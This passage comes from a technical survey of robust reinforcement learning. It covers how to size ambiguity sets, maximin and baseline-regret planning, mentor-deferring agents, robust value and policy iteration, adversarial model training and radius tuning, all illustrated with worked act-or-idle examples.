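They avoid this result by assuming that some state has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. The adversary can then do nothing worse than send the process to that state, and the learner doesn't need to know how to behave in unfamiliar states. With this assumption, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal robust policy from a limited number of practice episodes. The assumption suits an inventory problem in which a severe shortage ends the run with no further reward. Although the assumption helps the planner learn the maximin policy, that policy may still avoid every action with a vacuous set.

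### Longer horizons and average reward

A planner that looks further ahead can accept less risk. The risk threshold in the act-or-idle problem is proportional to (1 − γ)/γ, so it tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The table shows the value of acting multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on a per-step scale where idling is always worth 0.5.

| γ | Average length in steps | Risk threshold | Per-step value of acting at a risk of 0.001 |
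|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.053 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.09 |

If the planner maximises the long-run average reward, the threshold is zero. A process that keeps acting at any positive risk eventually falls into the trap, so its average reward is 0, while idling averages 0.5. Even one trial lowers the expected average, because it adds a chance of ending in the trap and its extra reward makes no difference over an infinite run. No finite record of safe trials can bring the upper limit on the risk to zero, so a planner who allows for the trap at all will idle whatever the data show.

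Idling is right for an average-reward planner whenever the true risk is positive, so it isn't always over-cautious. But the objective itself is extreme. At a risk of one in a million per step, acting would bring full reward for a million steps on average, yet the long-run average gives those steps no weight.

Results on robust average-reward problems usually rely on assumptions that rule out this difficulty. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the nominal model is uniformly ergodic, meaning that under every policy the process settles into one long-run pattern regardless of where it starts. The act-or-idle model is not uniformly ergodic, because under the idling policy a working process keeps working and a trapped one stays trapped.

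They also limit the radius. Their KL sets can't add transitions that the nominal model lacks, but the adversary could still remove the only exit from a bad state and so turn it into a trap. To prevent this, they require

δ ≤ p_min / (8m²),

where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability and m is roughly the number of steps after which the distributions reached from all starting states overlap. Every model in the set then keeps at least a fraction 1 − 1/(2m) of each nominal transition probability. Over m steps at least half of the overlap survives, so their measure of the time the process takes to settle can at most double.

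One of their examples has two states, with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Suppose the process switches state with probability 0.01 at each step. Then m is 1, so the radius may be at most 0.00125. At this limit, the adversary can lower the long-run average reward from 0.5 to about 0.26. Once the radius reaches about 0.01, the adversary can remove the exit from the second state, so a process that starts there earns nothing.

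Chen and colleagues need the limit for the mathematics to work, but the planner's data may not support a set that small. In this example, a set with a radius of 0.00125 needs roughly 1,500 observations to give 95 per cent coverage for a single state and action. A planner with fewer observations can use that radius only by assuming that the exit exists and is about as likely as estimated.

### Ruling out outcomes and borrowing evidence

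The simplest remedy is to treat every transition missing from the data as impossible. For an action that nobody has tried, every transition is missing, so this rule leaves no possible next state. For an action with a short record, the rule can be badly wrong. At γ = 0.99, idling is worth 50 and acting at a risk of 0.02 is worth 34. But at that risk, there is a 13 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials, and a planner that then rules out the trap will act.

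Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object to robust planning in general because the standard methods assume approximately known transition probabilities for every state and action. They argue that someone must already have observed every failure state the robust policy is supposed to avoid in order to get these probabilities.

Knowing how a system works is a better reason to rule out a transition than never having seen it in the data. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give the example of a battery whose owner buys and sells electricity. Physics determines how the charge responds to each action, and the owner's trades don't affect the market price. The model has about 1,000 state-action pairs, but the only unknown probabilities are those of moving between 10 price levels.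 The planner therefore learns about every action from each day of price data, including trades it has never made.

A planner without such knowledge may use evidence from similar actions or systems through a prior. Suppose it counts each trial on a similar machine as one tenth of a trial on its own. With a uniform prior, it needs the equivalent of 81 safe trials at γ = 0.95, so 810 safe trials on similar machines would justify acting. If it counted each as one hundredth, it would need 8,100. The planner has no data on the untried action to check this weight, so the choice depends on its judgement of how similar the machines are.

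With a uniform prior, the planner's decision can depend on how many states it uses to describe the same system. Suppose the planner splits the working condition into 199 equally good states. A uniform prior over all 200 states then gives the trap an average probability of 1 in 200 after an untried action. Even if the planner divides its error allowance of 0.05 among all 400 state-action pairs, the upper limit on the risk is about 0.044. This is below the threshold of 0.053, so the planner acts without any trials. With the original two states, the same kind of prior gives an upper limit of nearly 0.99, and the planner idles.

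### Falling back on a baseline

In many organisations the realistic alternative to a new policy is the present one. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true return is no lower than that of this baseline, π_B, and they solve

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π,P) − R(π_B,P) ].

Both terms use the same model P. The usual test instead accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return, which compares the two policies under different models.

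In one of their examples, the planner knows one state precisely, and the new policy earns 1 more there than the baseline. In another state, both policies take the same action, which brings either 10 or −10. The new policy's return is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The usual test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in both cases.

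If the ambiguity set contains the true model, the solution is never worse than the baseline, because keeping the baseline guarantees a difference of zero. Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the solution can fall short of the true optimum. The bound depends on the model errors under the optimal policy and under the baseline, with each error weighted by how often that policy visits the state. If the optimal policy relies heavily on untried actions, these errors are so large that the only guarantee left is that the solution is no worse than the baseline.

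The exact problem is NP-hard. A proposed approximation assumes that the transition probabilities for the baseline's own actions are known without error, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust Markov decision process. This is plausible if the data come from running the baseline, but the safety proof covers the approximation only if the assumption holds.

They tested the approximation on a model of customers using a website. With few samples, it improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did, whereas planning with the nominal model could do significantly worse than the baseline. However, they gathered the data with a policy that chose actions at random, so the experiment shows how well the method works with little data but provides little evidence about actions that people avoid because they seem too risky.

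In the act-or-idle problem, the choice of baseline determines whether the planner acts. Suppose the set contains every risk from 0 to 0.06. If the baseline is to idle, acting could be worse by 0.7, so the planner idles. If the baseline is to act, idling could be worse by 10, because the risk might be zero, so the planner acts. It would still act if the set contained every risk up to 1. Regret against a baseline therefore protects an organisation from changes that make things worse, but not from a baseline that is already dangerous.

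### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter design an idealised agent that can ask a mentor, such as a human operator, to choose an action. It starts with a prior over a countable collection of world models, which may depend on the whole history, and updates it with the data. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior probability. These form the ambiguity set.
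2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over the set.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case return is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

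If the collections contain the true world and the true mentor, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. Both results concern the limit of an infinite run. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps make it impossible to bound the agent's regret in general environments.

The main theorem deals with events that have never happened. Take any event E that isn't too complex for the agent's models to detect. With a probability of at least

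1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor may. Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior weight of a "doomsday" copy of that model, as a fraction of w.

The doomsday copy makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Data gathered before E therefore can't lower the copy's weight relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the ambiguity set, and any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent then either prefers another action or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance, because the collection contains a doomsday copy for every event of limited complexity.

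The same persistence that paralyses the act-or-idle planner makes this agent safe. The required β can be extremely close to 1. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. A long initial period under the mentor's control can raise w almost to 1, but c stays the same, so 1 − β must still be at most one in a hundred thousand.

The theorem covers good new events as well as bad ones. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But if it is simple enough to determine which actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never take them either. In the act-or-idle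 problem, this design leaves the risk of acting first to the mentor. The agent is also computationally intractable unless its collection of models is very simple.

### Choosing where to collect data

A planner who can run some trials should run them where they raise the guaranteed return most. *Targeted Uncertainty Reduction in Robust MDPs* (Gadot, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives the gradient of the robust return with respect to the ambiguity set's radius, which measures how much the guarantee would rise if the set shrank slightly. The paper uses this gradient to decide where to sample, and illustrates the method on a problem small enough to list every state.

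For L1 sets with a separate radius for each action, a small reduction in one radius raises the guarantee by about

(reduction) × (γ/2) × (discounted number of uses) × (range of next-state values),

where the number of uses is the expected count under the worst-case model. Suppose the policy uses action A 10 times and action B twice, with value ranges of 4 and 10. The guarantee is then twice as sensitive to A's radius. But if the planner already has 400 trials of A and only 25 of B, one more trial shrinks B's radius 64 times as much, because the radius falls as 1/√n. The next trial of B is therefore worth about 32 times as much as the next trial of A.

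An action that the policy never uses has a gradient of zero. In the act-or-idle problem, lowering the limit on the risk from 0.06 to 0.055 leaves the guarantee at 10, while lowering it to 0.02 raises the guarantee to 14.5. A planner who followed only the gradient would never test acting. To decide whether an avoided action is worth testing, the planner has to consider whether they would use it if the set were much smaller, and how likely the trials are to shrink the set that much.

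### When a trial can be the disaster

Song and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe exploration, where some actions are inherently dangerous. The risk in their setting comes from unreliable estimates and shrinks as data accumulate. In the act-or-idle problem, more data improve the estimate of e but don't make the next trial safer.

If there is only one process, testing brings no benefit of its own, because a failure ends the run before the planner can use what it has learned. Every safe step lowers the estimated risk, so a Bayesian planner that starts by acting never has a reason to stop. Before it has any evidence, it must therefore choose whether to act forever or idle forever. With γ = 0.95, acting is worth 13.3 on average under a uniform prior on risks from 0 to 0.06, so the planner acts. Under a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and the same γ, acting is worth 3.2, so it idles.

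With 1,000 separate machines, the planner can test acting on 82 of them for one step each. On average, the test will destroy 0.4 machines if the risk is 0.005 and 6.6 if it is 0.08, and each lost machine means forgoing about 10. If the risk is 0.005, the test passes 66 per cent of the time, and the remaining machines then gain about 8,300 in total. This calculation assumes that all the machines have the same risk, which makes the test informative, and that a failure in one leaves the others working. If one failure could disable the whole fleet, the planner faces the same problem as with a single process.

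## Computing the policy, exactly and with neural networks

If a planner can list every state and has chosen a rectangular set, a computer can find the maximin policy to any desired accuracy. Listing every state is impossible for a walking robot with continuous joint angles. Methods for such problems replace the ambiguity set with something easier to compute. Each substitute has a setting that serves as the radius, but the guarantees mostly weaken or disappear.

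### Robust value iteration

The standard algorithm for (s,a)-rectangular sets applies the robust Bellman equation until the values settle:

1. Start with any estimate v of the values, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in the set with the lowest expected value of v.
3. Give each state the value of its best action under these distributions.
4. If no value changed by more than a chosen tolerance, stop and use the best actions as the policy. Otherwise go back to step 2.

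Each round shrinks the error by a factor of γ. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and all values start at zero, getting every value to within 0.01 of its true value takes at most about 150 rounds at γ = 0.95, 920 at γ = 0.99 and 11,500 at γ = 0.999. The planner can tell when to stop without knowing the true values. In *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann prove that the policy's guarantee is within δ of the best possible once every value changes by less than (1 − γ)δ/2 in a round.

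For an L1 set, step 2 takes little more computation than sorting the next states by value. The computer then moves probability equal to half the radius from the highest-value states to the lowest.

In an example from Ho and colleagues, four next states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an action leads to them with estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The expected value is 2.6. At a radius of 0.6, the adversary takes 0.2 of probability from the best state and 0.1 from the second best, and moves this 0.3 to the worst state. The probabilities become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the expected value falls to 1.8.

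To complete the update, suppose a second action has always led to the state worth 2, and the planner has tried it more often, so its radius is 0.2. The adversary can move 0.1 of probability to the worst state, which lowers the expected value of the next state to 1.9. If both actions pay a reward of 1 and γ is 0.95, the first is worth 1 + 0.95 × 1.8 = 2.71 and the second 1 + 0.95 × 1.9 = 2.81. The robust planner picks the second action and sets the state's value to 2.81. An ordinary planner would value the actions at 3.47 and 2.90 and pick the first.

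The same calculation gives the worst-case value for every radius. In the example, the first action's worst-case value falls by 1.5 per unit of radius until the radius reaches 0.4, when the best state has no probability left. It then falls by 1 per unit up to a radius of 1.0 and by 0.5 per unit up to 1.8, where the worst state holds all the probability. Ho and colleagues follow this piecewise linear path to solve the problem for weighted L1 distances. A simple sort isn't enough for weighted distances, because the radius used by moving probability between two states depends on both states' weights, and the path can have up to S² pieces instead of S.

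### Policy iteration with a shrinking tolerance

Value iteration searches for the best action against the worst distribution in every round, even after the policy has stopped changing. Policy iteration avoids much of this work by alternating between improving a policy and evaluating it. In the robust version, however, the alternating maximisation and minimisation can cycle forever if the evaluation is only approximate. Ho and colleagues report that this has raised doubts about whether the early methods of Satia and Lave and of White and Eldeib converge.

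Their own algorithm, partial policy iteration, works as follows:

1. Carry out one full robust update and take the policy that does best in it.
2. Hold this policy fixed and compute its worst-case values approximately, which means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which only the adversary has choices.
3. Shrink the error allowed in step 2 by more than a factor of γ, and repeat.

The policy may get worse for a few rounds, but the bound on its shortfall from the best guarantee shrinks by a factor of γ per round, the same rate as for value iteration. In practice, Ho and colleagues report that their method was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration. It is also the first policy iteration method with a proof of convergence for s-rectangular sets.

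### Dividing one budget among several actions

When an s-rectangular set gives the adversary one budget for all the actions in a state, the planner can raise its guarantee by randomising, as in the earlier one-step problem. Randomising helps because the adversary can't be sure of using the budget on the action the planner takes.

Suppose a second action leads to the four states above with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for an expected value of 2.3, and the L1 distances for the two actions may total at most 0.5. Always taking the first action guarantees 1.9, and always taking the second guarantees 1.6. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 2.075. Each unit of L1 distance used on either action lowers that action's value by 1.5, but the planner takes each action only half the time, so the average falls by 0.75 per unit, from 2.45 to 2.075. If one action's value fell more slowly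 than the other's, the planner would take the slower-falling one more often.

A computer can find this guarantee by bisection. For each target value it tries, it calculates the total budget the adversary needs to push both actions down to that value. Pushing them down to 2.0 takes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is over budget, so the planner can guarantee more than 2.0. Pushing them down to 2.1 takes about 0.47, which is within budget, so the planner can't guarantee more than 2.1. Repeatedly halving the interval between 2.0 and 2.1 leads to 2.075.

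Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, use this idea to build fast algorithms for several distances. The table shows how the computation needed to update all states once grows with the number of states S and actions A. The last column gives the result for 1,000 states and 10 actions, using base-2 logarithms and omitting constants and terms for numerical accuracy.

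| Set and method | Growth | Relative to an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary update) | AS² | 1 |
| KL or Burg entropy | AS² log A | 3 |
| Weighted L1 | AS² log S | 10 |
| Weighted L1, earlier algorithm | AS³ log S | 10,000 |
| Weighted 2-norm, which includes chi-square | AS³ | 1,000 |
| Any of these, general-purpose solver | A³S³ | 100,000 |

In experiments, the new algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers. Computation time is therefore a weak reason to prefer one of these distances over another when S is in the thousands, except for the weighted 2-norm. The algorithms require the ambiguity set to limit a sum of distances, one for each action, so they don't cover factor sets.

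### Penalties in place of a set

When there are too many states to list, a planner usually trains a neural network on past records to predict the next state and reward. This network is called a world model. A second network represents the policy and learns by acting inside the world model. The policy may then exploit the model's errors, especially in situations that the records hardly cover.

The usual protection is to train several world models, called an ensemble, on the same records and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever their predictions disagree. The penalty per unit of disagreement serves as the radius. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such penalties are heuristics without formal performance guarantees. The models can also agree on a wrong prediction. If 100 trials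 of an action never led to the trap, every model may predict that it never will, and the penalty is then zero.

A planner could instead treat the ensemble as a finite ambiguity set and use the lowest return that any member predicts. If the n models and the true one were independent draws from the same posterior, the true return of a policy chosen beforehand would fall below all n estimates with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With seven models, the true return would then be at least as high as the lowest estimate with probability at least 87.5 per cent. But networks trained on the same records aren't independent draws from a posterior, and training the policy against them makes the estimate too high.

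Regularization replaces the inner search over the adversary's choices with a penalty that the planner subtracts. If the adversary may choose any vector within an L1 radius ψ of the estimated probabilities, even one that is not a probability distribution, the lowest expected value is the estimated expected value minus ψ times the largest absolute value of any next state. The result is still a valid lower bound because this larger set contains the original.

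However, the bound can be very loose because the enlarged set can include vectors that are not probability distributions. In the four-state example at a radius of 0.6, the penalty is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which lowers the expected value from 2.6 to 0.2. The true worst case is 1.8, and no real distribution could give less than 1, the value of the worst state. Ho and colleagues make the same objection to a 2021 method by Derman and co-authors, which treats s-rectangular problems as ordinary ones with penalties that depend on both the policy and its values. That method takes almost no longer than ordinary planning, but its policies can be over-cautious, and the radius has to shrink in proportion to 1/√S.

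### Averaging over simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn masses, friction and other parameters, and maximises the average return. The width of the parameter range takes the place of the ambiguity set's radius. The method gives no worst-case guarantee, because the policy with the highest average return can still do badly in part of the range.

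In the act-or-idle problem at γ = 0.95, suppose the training risks are uniform between 0 and m. The average value of acting is

ln(1 + 19m) / (0.95m),

which stays above 10, the value of idling, until m reaches about 0.132. A maximin planner with the same range stops acting when m reaches 0.053. Between these limits, averaging produces a policy that acts even though it would do worse than idling at the top of the range. At a risk of 0.13, acting is worth only 5.8.

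Widening the range therefore affects the maximin planner only through the new worst model, while the averaging planner weights every new model by its share of the range. For the averaging planner, the range acts as a prior and needs to be justified like one.

### Training against an adversarial model

Adversarial training still optimizes the policy for the worst case but searches for that case by gradient steps, which update the policy network to raise the return and the world model to lower it. ROMBRL, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from the world model that best fits the records and lets the adversary choose any model whose average KL divergence from it, over the recorded states and actions, is at most ε. If the divergence exceeds ε, the algorithm raises the weight on a penalty until the divergence falls back within the limit.

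This radius is less strict than it looks because ε limits only the average divergence over the recorded pairs, so the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few of them. With ε = 10, the divergence could reach 1,000 at one per cent of the pairs if the model stayed unchanged at the rest. Outside the recorded data, only the network's structure limits the adversary.

Earlier methods such as RAMBO update the policy and the model in turn, each as though the other were fixed. ROMBRL treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, so each policy update accounts for how the worst model will change in response. This works only if the model learns faster than the policy. In one test on a simulated hopping robot, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the score fell to about 3 when the policy learned at least as fast as the model.

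Chen and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots on fixed datasets and then added random noise to the robots' movements. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each change in state. The table gives average scores over nine tasks. MOBILE uses an ensemble penalty, and EDAC learns without a world model.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
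| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL scores 3 points lower than MOBILE without noise and 8 points higher with it. But this noise is random, so the test doesn't show how the policies would perform under the worst model in the set. Some of the differences may also come from failed training runs. On one hopper task with noise, MOBILE averaged 79.6 over three runs with a standard deviation of 45.5. In separate tests on a learned simulator of a fusion reactor, ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47, against 68 for the best competitor and 168 for RAMBO. RAMBO uses an adversary but did worse than methods without one, so an adversary alone doesn't make a policy robust. ROMBRL takes about 32 milliseconds per training epoch, compared with 28 for RAMBO and 18 for MOBILE.

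The most informative test for choosing a radius used the hopper at noise levels of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, with radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. At 5 per cent noise, a small radius was enough. At 20 per cent, a radius of 1 did poorly, and radii of 20 or 50 restored the performance. The best radius therefore depended on how much the world would differ from the records, which can't be estimated from the records. A radius based on sampling error would have been the same at all three noise levels and would have shrunk with more data.

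ROMBRL comes with a guarantee. If the set contains the true model and the algorithm solves the maximin problem exactly, the policy's shortfall from the best possible return is at most

√C/(1 − γ)² × √(4ε + a term that shrinks with more data),

where C measures how poorly the records cover the situations that the best policy would meet. At the radius of 10 that Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments, this says nothing useful. Even with C = 1 and unlimited data, the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 63,000, while the highest possible return is 100. The practical algorithm also solves the maximin problem only approximately.

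*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) gives a convergence guarantee for policy search in systems that follow differential equations. The adversary picks parameters from a bounded region, whose size serves as the radius. The main algorithm finds a nearly worst model before each policy update. Under smoothness conditions and a limit on how much the worst model shifts between updates, it converges to the best worst-case cost, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many samples. The guarantee applies only to the chosen region, which may not contain the true system.

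### Unsolvable training tasks

An adversary with too much freedom can stop the policy from learning at all. Dennis and co-authors described this failure in 2020, in work on automatically generating training environments. In their mazes, the adversary placed the walls and the learner had to reach a goal. An adversary rewarded only for the learner's failure can wall off the goal. Every policy then gets zero return, so the gradient is zero and the learner has no direction in which to improve.

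The same thing happens in a robust Markov decision process with vacuous sets, where actions differ only in their immediate reward. If the task gives a reward only at the end, as a maze does, all actions look equally good.

Dennis and co-authors added a second learner and rewarded the adversary for the difference between the two learners' returns, which is an estimate of regret. Both learners get a return of zero in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gets no reward for building one. ROMBRL instead limits the changes the adversary may make. A third approach starts with a small radius for the ambiguity set and increases it as the policy improves.

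Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, take this third approach with KL sets. After each round of training, their algorithm sets

new radius = old radius + η × [ 2α(target − old radius) − βγ/(1 − γ) ].

Here β is the average amount by which the worst-case value of the next state falls per unit of radius. The first term pulls the radius towards its target, and the second holds it back while a larger radius would sharply lower the worst-case value under the current policy. The constants η and α set the speed and the strength of the pull.

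The two terms balance when the radius is still βγ/[2α(1 − γ)] below the target. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.1 and α = 10, this gap is about 0.5, so if the target were 1, the final policy would have trained against a set only about half as wide as intended. The convergence result of Satheesh and colleagues includes an error term from this gap that further training doesn't remove. A planner who chose the target for its coverage would lose that coverage unless α is large.

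They tested the method with three learning algorithms on four simulated robots. After training, they added sensor noise, random actions or changes to the physics. They report that return rose by 24.1 per cent on average. The table gives average returns over five training runs with PPO, one of the three algorithms, when each physical parameter could be off by up to 50 per cent.

| Robot | No robustness | Fixed large radius | Self-paced radius |
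|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| Walker2d | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| HalfCheetah | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Humanoid | 127 | 128 | 215 |

For two of the four robots, training at a fixed large radius produced a much worse policy than ordinary training did, even in the disturbed conditions that robustness is meant for. The self-paced method has the highest average in every row, but its lead over ordinary training is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only for HalfCheetah. The experiment also included a baseline labelled domain randomization, but all the schedules in the comparison set the radius, so the results provide little evidence about randomizing the physics.

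The role of the ambiguity set in these results is unclear. These simulators are deterministic in their standard versions, and a KL set of this kind around a deterministic model contains only that model, whatever the radius. If the training used the standard versions without added noise, an exact maximin policy would be the same at every radius. The differences between the columns would then come from the training procedure, in which a neural network estimates β, and the radius would only set the strength of a penalty that does not correspond to any set of models.

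## Tuning the size by testing the policy

A confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for misspecification, such as a wrong description of the states or an environment that has changed since the planner gathered the records. In the hopping-robot tests, for example, the best radius depended on noise that the records didn't show. The planner can instead tune the radius by testing policies on models or data not used to build the set.

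### Solving for a range of radii

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a range of radii, from zero up to one so large that the set excludes nothing.
2. Solve the robust problem for each radius.
3. Compute each policy's return under every test model.
4. Plot the average return of each policy against its lowest return, or against a low percentile if there are many test models.
5. Choose a point on the plot.

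Suppose the act-or-idle planner has a third action, "act slowly", which pays 0.8 per step and carries a quarter of the risk of acting. At γ = 0.95 it is worth 0.8/(0.05 + 0.2375e), where e is the risk of acting. If the ambiguity set holds every e from 0 to m, the planner acts when m is below 0.019, acts slowly when m is between 0.019 and 0.126, and idles when m is higher. The planner has reliable risk estimates from ten other sites that run the same process. The risk is 0.005 at six of them, 0.02 at three and 0.08 at one.

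| Largest risk in the set | Policy | Average return over the sites | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.019 | act | 16.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.019 to 0.126 | act slowly | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| above 0.126 | idle | 10 | 10 |

Acting slowly lowers the average return by 7 per cent and raises the lowest return by 46 per cent, and planners may reasonably disagree about whether to accept that trade-off. Idling is worse than acting slowly on both measures. The tests therefore rule out any m above 0.126, unless the planner has reason to fear higher risks than those at the ten sites. The exact radius hardly matters, because every m between 0.019 and 0.126 gives the same policy.

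### Trade-off curves

Xu and Mannor proposed computing the whole curve in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006). They keep the ambiguity set fixed and maximise

λ × (nominal return) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case return)

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. The solutions are the Pareto efficient policies, those for which no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. When only the rewards are uncertain, the best policy changes at a finite number of weights, and a linear programming method can step from one to the next. The planner then picks a policy after seeing what each costs.

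In their example, the planner decides when to replace a wearing machine whose running costs are uncertain. The policy that is best under the nominal costs has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The maximin policy, at the other end of the curve, has an expected cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, so it raises the nominal cost by 12 per cent and lowers the worst-case cost by 12 per cent. Xu and Mannor also drew 300 sets of running costs at random from the allowed ranges. Policies near the nominal end of the curve had lower average costs, while those near the robust end did better on a score that heavily penalises high costs.

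The method doesn't carry over to uncertain transitions. Xu and Mannor show why with a state that the process can reach by two routes. In that state the planner chooses between a sure reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. On one route, the nominal model never leads to the state, so only the worst case counts and the planner should take the 5. On the other route, both models lead to the state, and with equal weights the gamble is worth an average of 6, so the planner should take the gamble. The best action therefore depends on how the process reached the state, and planning over whole histories is generally intractable.

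Varying the radius avoids this difficulty, but it can miss good compromises. Grand-Clément proves that maximising the worst return over a finite list of models doesn't necessarily recover every Pareto optimal policy. In the example, a planner with a fleet could run a third of its machines at full speed and the rest slowly. This would give 15.3 on average and 10.4 at the worst site, between the first two rows of the table. By varying the radius, the planner could reach this mix only at the radius where the two actions tie.

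Sometimes the policies along the curve perform so similarly that the choice hardly matters. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément compare nominal and robust policies at three radii. With an s-rectangular set at the largest radius, the worst-case return is 85.46 for the nominal policy and 86.62 for the robust one. With a factor set, the two policies have the same worst-case return to two decimals at all three radii.

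### Why a small radius can be cheap

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, explain why the first bit of robustness often costs little. They study one-off decisions, such as how to divide money among assets, and measure performance on new data. The adversary may pick any distribution but pays a penalty for its distance from the data, and a parameter δ plays the part of the radius by making that penalty smaller. For small δ,

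worst-case objective ≈ mean − (δ/2c) × variance,

where c is a constant that depends on the distance. The robust decision therefore shifts from the nominal one towards lower variance, by an amount proportional to δ.

The mean is flat at its maximum, so a small shift lowers it only in proportion to δ². The variance generally isn't flat there, so it falls in proportion to δ. For example, if a shift of x changes the mean to 10 − x² and the variance to 4 − 2x, then x = 0.1 lowers the mean by 0.1 per cent and the variance by 5 per cent. With limited data, another effect can raise or lower the mean slightly, but it disappears as the number of observations grows.

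The planner can't compute the true mean and variance, so Gotoh and colleagues estimate them with the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement.
2. Compute the robust decision from the new dataset for each δ.
3. Evaluate each decision on the original data.
4. Repeat many times, then plot the mean against the variance for each δ.

They applied this to choosing among ten assets using 50 months of returns. At δ = 3, the estimated variance was 42 per cent lower than without robustness, and the expected utility was only 0.07 per cent lower. They consider values of δ between 2 and 5 reasonable. The usual confidence levels of 90 to 99 per cent gave decisions at the conservative end of the curve, while tuning for the highest mean gave δ = 0, which means no robustness. In a second problem, classifying breast tumours by logistic regression, a little robustness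 raised the mean by 1.1 per cent and cut the variance by 33 per cent.

This result may not hold for Markov decision processes, because it assumes that the decision can change smoothly and that the reward is a smooth concave function of it. A planner with a few distinct actions keeps the same one until the radius reaches a switching point, then switches abruptly to another. In the three-action example, the first switch lowers the average return by 7 per cent. The bootstrap also draws only on the original data, so it measures sensitivity to sampling error but not to changes in the environment.

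### Cross-validation

A planner who wants to pick a single radius needs a rule. Cross-validation picks the radius whose policies perform best on data that the planner set aside:

1. Split the records into parts, for example by site or by year.
2. For each radius, build the ambiguity set from all parts but one and solve the robust problem.
3. Estimate a model from the remaining part and compute the policy's return under it.
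4. Repeat until each part has served as the test, and combine the results for each radius into a score.
5. Rebuild the set from all the records with the best-scoring radius.

The rule needs test data that differ from the training data in the ways the future may differ from the past. If the planner splits the transitions at random, every part contains the same seasons, sites and measurement faults, so the test can detect only sampling error.

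The choice of score for the policy matters as much as how the data are split. With the ten sites as test data, a planner who scores by average return picks a limit below 0.019 and acts, while one who scores by the lowest return acts slowly. The second choice depends on a single site with a risk of 0.08. Without that site, acting slowly raises the lowest return by only 0.1 instead of 3.7. If one in ten sites has this risk, a sample of ten will include none of them 35 per cent of the time.

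Rare failures cause a similar problem within each site. If the risk of failure is 0.005, there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 held-out trials contain no failure, and the test model then puts the risk of acting at zero. The planner needs another data set to measure the chosen policy's return, because the optimizer's curse also inflates the best score among many radii.

### Detection-error probabilities

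The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent limit the adversary to models that would be hard to tell from the nominal one with the data at hand. Their rule works as follows:

1. Solve the robust problem for some radius and note the worst-case model that the adversary picks.
2. Simulate many records from the nominal model, each as long as the real record.
3. For each simulated record, guess which of the two models produced it by checking which gives it the higher likelihood. Count the wrong guesses.
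4. Do the same with records simulated from the worst-case model, and average the two error rates.
5. Raise the radius until this average, the detection-error probability, falls to a chosen threshold.

The probability is 50 per cent if the models are identical and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart from the data. Thresholds of 10 or 20 per cent are common.

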